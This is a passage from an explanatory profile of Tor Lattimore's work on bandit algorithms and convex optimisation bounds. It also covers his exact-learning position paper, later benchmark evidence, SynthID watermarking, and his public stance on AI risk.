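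Gábor Bartók, Szepesvári and others had established most of this by 2014, but they left out games with actions that are optimal only on a border, where they tie with other actions. "Don't know" is such an action when its loss is exactly $\tfrac12$, since it ties with the other two answers when half the emails are spam and is worse than one of them otherwise. These actions can be worth playing for the information they give, but only in the right proportion. The 2018 algorithm shifts some probability to them from the neighbouring actions on either side. Lattimore and Szepesvári also found mistakes in earlier proofs, including one that wrongly swapped an expectation and a maximum.

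### Finding the bottom of a bowl

The third problem has infinitely many actions. In bandit convex optimisation, the learner picks a point in a $d$-dimensional region, and its loss is the value of an unknown bowl-shaped function at that point. It sees only that value, perhaps with noise, and not which way the function slopes. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, gives the example of a chef choosing the temperature and baking time for a soufflé, so $d=2$. The function stays the same in the stochastic version but can change every round in the adversarial version. In both, the learner gets only one try per round, which Lattimore illustrates with a postal service that decides each day how much to load on a donkey whose tiredness varies unpredictably.

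The first algorithms, from 2004 and 2005, had regret of order $n^{3/4}$. In the following decade Sébastien Bubeck and others proved that $\sqrt n$ is possible, and the question became how the bound depends on $d$. By 2017 Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee and Ronen Eldan had reached $d^{9.5}\sqrt n$. In *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2020), Lattimore reduced this to $d^{2.5}\sqrt n$, again up to logarithms. For $d=10$, the factor multiplying $\sqrt n$ falls from about 3.2 billion to 316. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $n$, so the older bound is informative only after about $10^{19}$ rounds, and the new one after about 100,000.

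His proof begins by supposing that the learner knows the probabilities with which the adversary picks its functions, instead of looking for one strategy that works against every adversary. A minimax theorem guarantees that the worst-case regret is the same either way. He and Szepesvári had used this approach for partial monitoring in 2019. The learner then needs to choose points so that it learns a lot whenever it might be losing a lot.

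In one dimension the choice is simple. Let $g$ be the learner's current average guess of the function, and suppose that $g$ is 0.5 at both $-1$ and $1$ and lower in between. Suppose the true function $f$ has its minimum outside this interval, with a value of 0.1 at the point 2. If $f(-1)$ is 0.5, matching $g$, then by convexity $f(1)$ is at most about 0.23, the height at 1 of the straight line from $(-1,\,0.5)$ to $(2,\,0.1)$, whereas $g(1)$ is 0.5. So $f$ has to differ from $g$ at one of the two ends, and a learner that plays both will detect the difference. Covering every possible minimum requires a short list of intervals of different sizes, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

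In higher dimensions, the interval becomes a convex body and the learner plays points on its surface. Spreading them evenly works badly if the body is long and thin, so Lattimore first changes coordinates to make its surface area as small as possible for its volume. The argument uses the minimax theorem, so it proves that a good strategy exists without showing how to find one.

To find algorithms, Lattimore took a different approach with András György, a DeepMind colleague he had worked with since 2014. *A Second-Order Method for Stochastic Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore and György, 2023) described a simple method for the stochastic version without constraints, with regret of order $d^{1.5}\sqrt n$ once $n$ is large. The learner draws a point from a bell-shaped distribution around its current guess and plays it. In one dimension, it multiplies the loss by the point's signed distance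 from the guess and divides by the variance. The result is very noisy, but on average it equals the slope of a slightly blurred version of the function. A similar formula estimates the curvature. The learner can then take Newton steps, which are shorter in directions where the function curves sharply.

*Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), by Fokkema, van der Hoeven, Lattimore and Jack Mayo, extended the method to constrained regions and to adversarial losses with regret of order $d^{3.5}\sqrt n$. An adversary can make the minimum appear to be in one place until the learner has narrowed its search, then move it, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to restart. In 2025, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Alireza Bakhtiari also published a paper on Thompson sampling for convex bandits.

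Two results from 2026 nearly settle the dependence on $d$, and AI models had a part in both. The best lower bound had long been $d\sqrt n$, which came from linear functions. Lattimore called this "a bit miserable" in his book draft, since it was hard to believe that no curved function was harder than a linear one. In July, Rajaraman and Han (2026) proved in *The Price of Hidden Curvature* that some curved functions are harder. Their functions give useful information about the minimum only inside a narrow tube whose position is unknown, so the learner has to find the tube before it can start looking for the minimum. This raises the bound to $d^{4/3}\sqrt n$ for large $n$. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under the two researchers' guidance.

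In November, *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, including Lattimore, 2026) reached the rate that Bubeck, Lee and Eldan had conjectured in 2017. The algorithm is again a Newton method. It restarts only when it has done better than every point in the region it is searching, so a restart never adds to the regret. The proof grew out of discussions with GPT-6 Astra, and the group dates it to November 1, when the model first judged it correct. Less than 17 hours after the group uploaded a draft, someone using the name mt0-svg uploaded a manuscript with the same rate for losses fixed in advance.

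For adversarial losses the bounds now stand as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Date | Source | Factor in front of $\sqrt n$ | For $d=10$ | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bubeck, Lee and Eldan | $d^{9.5}$ | 3.2 billion | only with $d^{10.5}$ |
| 2020 | Lattimore | $d^{2.5}$ | 316 | no |
| 2024 | Fokkema and van der Hoeven | $d^{3.5}$ | 3,162 | yes |
| March 2026 | Lattimore's second book | $d^{2.5}$ | 316 | yes |
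| November 2026 | Bakhtiari and colleagues | $d^{1.5}$ | 32 | yes |
| July 2026 | Rajaraman and Han | at least $d^{4/3}$ | 22 | |

A factor of $d^{1/6}$ remains, which is about 1.5 for ten dimensions. The new algorithm also needs more computation per round the longer it runs.

### The two books

Cambridge University Press published *Bandit Algorithms* in 2020. Lattimore and Szepesvári write in the preface that they had hoped to make the book comprehensive, but the literature was too large. They settled for preparing readers to explore it themselves and adapt algorithms to their own applications. Hutter and Orseau were among the proofreaders. The publisher agreed to a free PDF, and the book has a companion blog.

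The book's 38 chapters run from the two-lever machine to partial monitoring and Markov decision processes, with the three-action example in a section called "Clouds Looming for Optimism". The Cambridge edition has 536 pages and more than 350 exercises. Lai, who helped prove the 1985 lower bound, says in an endorsement that the book meets a need in teaching and research, including in a course he was developing at Stanford. His endorsement appears on the publisher's page, so it is weak evidence that the book is widely used, though Lai was a leading expert on the subject.

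Lattimore's second book is narrower, and he wrote it alone. It grew out of his online notes, and Cambridge University Press' catalogue page *Optimization, OR and risk analysis* dates publication to March 2026. In the draft he sorts the known methods into five families, works through most of them, and marks some exercises as unsolved problems. He calls many of the applications he lists "aspirational" and says that companies that tune machine learning systems automatically mostly use other methods, because the simple convex bandit algorithms are slow and the better ones are hard to implement.

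The book's clearest use so far has been in research. Bakhtiari and colleagues borrowed its method for letting an algorithm sample points outside the permitted region, along with its form of the Newton step, and used them to beat the book's best adversarial bound eight months after the book was published.

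## What has he said about general intelligence and safety?

In his thesis, Lattimore hoped for a universal agent. His fullest later statement on general intelligence seems to be a position paper from June 2025. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training methods cannot make AI systems reason reliably, and that researchers should aim for a stricter goal called exact learning. The other two authors are Szepesvári and Nevena Lazić, also of DeepMind. The paper does not separate Lattimore's views from his co-authors'.

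### An average and a worst case

Their argument is about deduction, which means drawing conclusions from facts and rules, as people do when they apply tax law or work out an insurance payout. A few rules can settle an enormous number of cases, including new ones. But one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37 per cent of the time.

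Developers train language models on examples, adjusting the model until its errors on them are small. The theory behind this promises a low average error on new questions, provided they come from the same source as the training examples. In symbols, training tries to minimise

$$L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $x$ is a question, $y$ is its answer, and $\mu$ is the distribution that questions and answers come from. The loss $\ell$ is 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Exact learning replaces the average over questions with the worst case:

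$$L^*(\theta)=\sup_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\big].$$

The supremum runs over every valid question. Suppose all questions are equally likely, each has one right answer, and a model fails on one in a million. Its average loss is 0.000001, but its worst-case loss is 1, the same as for a model that gets every question wrong.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced exact learning in the 1980s. György and colleagues think developers of general-purpose systems already want exact learning without saying so. They can't know what users will ask, so they test a model on many benchmarks, add training data where it fails, and repeat the process. Doing well on every possible distribution of questions amounts to exact learning, because a distribution could put all its weight on a single question the model gets wrong.

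They apply the standard only where rules determine the answer. In image or speech recognition, only examples define the right answer, and they accept that no system can be expected to get every new case right.

### Comparing two numbers

Their main example shows how much the two goals can differ. A learner sees random pairs of 50-bit numbers, each labelled "yes" or "no". The hidden rule is either "the first number is greater than the second" or "the first number is at least as large as the second". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens on average once in $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) pairs. Until a tie appears, both rules produce the same data, and the learner can only guess between them. At a million examples a second, the first tie would take about 36 years on average. The formal theorem is slightly weaker, giving any learner with fewer than $2^{49}$ examples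 at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

A learner that picks the wrong rule does very well by the statistical standard, because it errs on only one random pair in $10^{15}$. But people don't ask about random pairs. For example, whether a benefit starts "at 65" or "over 65" matters to everyone who is exactly 65.

A learner that preferred one rule would avoid the problem whenever that rule was the true one. György and colleagues show that a learner without such preferences can't. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the binary forms of the two numbers reverses their order. For example, 6 and 5, written 110 and 101, become 001 and 010, which are 1 and 2. If "yes" and "no" are also swapped, the data for "at least" become data for "greater than". A learner that treats 0 and 1 alike, and "yes" and "no" alike, must therefore do equally well on both rules, and needs an enormous number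 of random examples to learn either. Standard neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, have symmetries of this kind.

This theorem is about learning a rule from random examples alone. A language model that has already learned from text what "at least" means has an advantage, because a user can state the rule in words. The theorem doesn't show that a trained language model will get ties wrong, only that a low average error doesn't guarantee exactness.

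Far fewer examples are needed when a teacher chooses them. Suppose the rule is whether a whole number from 0 to 100 is at least 65. A teacher can give two examples, 64 with "no" and 65 with "yes". A maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, will place it at 64.5 and get every number right. György and colleagues prove that at most $2d+2$ well-chosen examples are enough for linear rules of this kind with $d$ inputs. Two 50-bit numbers make 100 inputs, so 202 examples can replace a quadrillion in that case.

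The 202 examples have to suit both the rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect a neural network to learn very little from them, and they warn that a more powerful learner needs a larger set, which may be infeasible to compute. The teacher must also already know the rule, which they think is realistic for reasoning because people know what a valid inference looks like.

### Teaching the steps

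György and colleagues cite work from 2023 by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logic problem perfectly, then found that ordinary training on instances of the same problem could destroy the perfect solution. This is likely because training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a smoother quantity than the number of errors, and the weights that minimise this loss need not give the right answer on every input.

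For their own experiment, they used logic puzzles with invented rules. In one puzzle, the rule is that anyone frail is grumpy, the given fact is "frail", and the question is whether "grumpy" follows. The puzzles had 5 to 20 such properties, up to 40 rules, and chains of up to six steps. They were of two types. "Rule-priority" puzzles start from random facts and rules, which determine the answers. "Label-priority" puzzles start from the answers, with facts and rules chosen to fit. Honghua Zhang and colleagues had found in 2023 that a transformer trained on one type became nearly perfect at it but did badly on the other, although the logic is the same. Such a model has presumably learned a shortcut, such as counting the rules, since more rules usually make more things provable.

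György and colleagues trained a transformer on rule-priority puzzles in two ways, with the answers alone and with the working as well. Each line of the working applies one rule and adds one new fact, until the question is settled. The model trained with the working was far more accurate, scoring 1.0 on new rule-priority puzzles and 0.999 on label-priority puzzles. It had to learn only how to take one step, which it could then repeat.

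They point out that this is still not exact learning, and even the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. They tested on 2,048 random puzzles, and a model that fails one in a thousand would get a perfect score on a test of that size about one time in eight. The experiment also supports their opponents, because the model was trained with ordinary statistical methods and changing what it had to write removed nearly all the errors.

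### Objections, and the claim about safety

György and colleagues admit that nobody may be able to tell whether a model has learned exactly. Checking the number-comparison rule by brute force would take $2^{100}$ tests. They suggest instead using mathematical proofs about the network, or programs that search for inputs on which it fails. They also argue that a goal can guide research even when no one can confirm that a particular model has reached it.

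Another objection is that learning can be kept away from the parts that must be correct. In AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, a learned model suggests steps and a separate program checks them. If the model is poor, the search takes longer, but the checker still rejects false proofs. György and colleagues accept this for games and formal mathematics. But questions in ordinary language must first be translated into symbols, and the translator is itself a learned system. They cite a 2025 theorem prover whose translations were correct 76 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

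They don't consider the objection that people are generally intelligent without being exact. People make mistakes in arithmetic and catch many of them by checking their work. The title calls exact learning "essential for general intelligence", but the argument supports only the narrower claim that it is essential for general intelligence with flawless deduction.

The strongest objection is that current methods are working. György and colleagues concede that these methods have brought advances few people could have imagined ten years earlier. Adding data benchmark by benchmark might eventually produce something like the well-chosen set in the number example, or at least remove enough mistakes for practical purposes. They reply, in part, that progress would be faster if researchers named the real goal.

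The rest of the reply is about safety. It says that as models become more capable and people let them act more independently, "even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if they lead to a potentially catastrophic outcome." A system that fails once in a million decisions would fail ten times a day, on average, if it made ten million decisions a day. If a single failure could be disastrous, average performance is the wrong thing to measure. A similar problem arises in Lattimore's early work on universal agents, where an agent that falls into a trap can't make up for it later.

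Exact reasoning would remove only one source of danger, however. György and colleagues also write that flawless deduction "ensures safety and reliability", which goes too far, because a system can reason perfectly from false information or towards a harmful goal. AIXI makes no mistakes of inference, but a bad enough prior can still keep it on a terrible policy. The four authors don't discuss how to give a system good goals.

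### The evidence since 2025

György and colleagues expected people to keep finding simple problems that new models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

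Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail in normal use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Still, it shows the difference between a good average and dependable behaviour, which is the subject of the 2025 paper.

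It is weaker evidence on deduction, because 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. György and colleagues had excluded image recognition from their demand for exactness, so most of these failures neither support nor refute their argument. Extra reasoning time helped much more on text and symbols than on images, which fits their finding that written working reduces errors.

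Mathematics provides the best evidence against them. Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI model, Claude, is 17 million lines long. If a model made one mistake per million lines, a text of that length would contain about 17 mistakes, and a single mistake can invalidate a proof.

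But the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported within hours that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The model that helped find the proof didn't need to be exact, because the checkers would have rejected a false step. Such models also helped Lattimore's group with its November 2026 bandit result.

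György and colleagues had allowed for checkers, but also wrote that the statistical approach is least suited to engineering, mathematics and science. This now looks wrong for mathematics, at least when the problem can be stated formally.

### Where no checker exists

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. That effort is reasonable for one famous problem. But when someone asks a chatbot whether they owe tax on a gift, the problem is new, and no expert will examine the translation of their story into formal rules.

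Checking against human-written answers also produces errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense, so a model that answered correctly would have lost marks.

György and colleagues suggest training a second model to judge answers, since judging them may be easier than producing them. The second model, rather than the first, must then be exact and never accept a wrong answer. Answers also have to be checked before the system acts on them, because a payment or a medical instruction may be impossible to take back, whereas a false line in a proof does no harm before it is checked.

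So outside checking makes exact learning unnecessary in formal mathematics, and probably in software with precisely written requirements. Elsewhere, a smaller version of the same problem remains in the translator or the judge. Whether that part needs exact learning or only a very low error rate depends on how much harm a single mistake can do.

### SynthID

Lattimore currently works on SynthID, DeepMind's system for marking AI-generated content, and describes this work only as "provenance", meaning where a piece of content came from. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which DeepMind announced in 2023, before Lattimore joined the team. No source credits him with any particular part of the system.

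The watermark is a change to the image too slight for people to notice. After an AI model has made a picture, a neural network called an encoder adds the mark, and a second network, called a decoder, later checks for it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can be used with any image generator. The mark can also carry a short message.

A simpler approach is to attach a label to the file, but websites often strip such labels by accident, and anyone can remove them. Another is to guess from the picture whether an AI made it. Gowal and colleagues consider this less reliable, and even a correct guess doesn't reveal which system made the picture.

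By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. At that scale, small error rates matter. Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID with other methods, setting each detector to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. At that rate, a detector would raise a million false alarms in a billion unmarked images, so anyone running such a service has to decide how much certainty to require and when to give no answer.

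The mark should survive everyday changes such as compression, but a stronger mark or a longer message is harder to keep invisible. People may also try to remove the mark, or forge it on a real photograph to make it look fake. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, and they aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. A picture without the mark may still be AI-generated, since some generators don't use SynthID.

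### Risk and governance

Beyond the safety argument in the 2025 paper, a brief web search found no interview, post or open letter in which Lattimore takes a position on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI. He doesn't discuss either on his website.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The copy of the signatures that akrolsmir (2026) posted on 28 July has 867 names, including Jan Leike, Lattimore's co-author on Thompson sampling, who is now at Anthropic. Lattimore's name is not on it, but he may have been one of another 267 people who had signed anonymously, or may have signed later, since Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,300 by September. People also have many reasons for not signing, so the absence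 of his name is no evidence of what he thinks.
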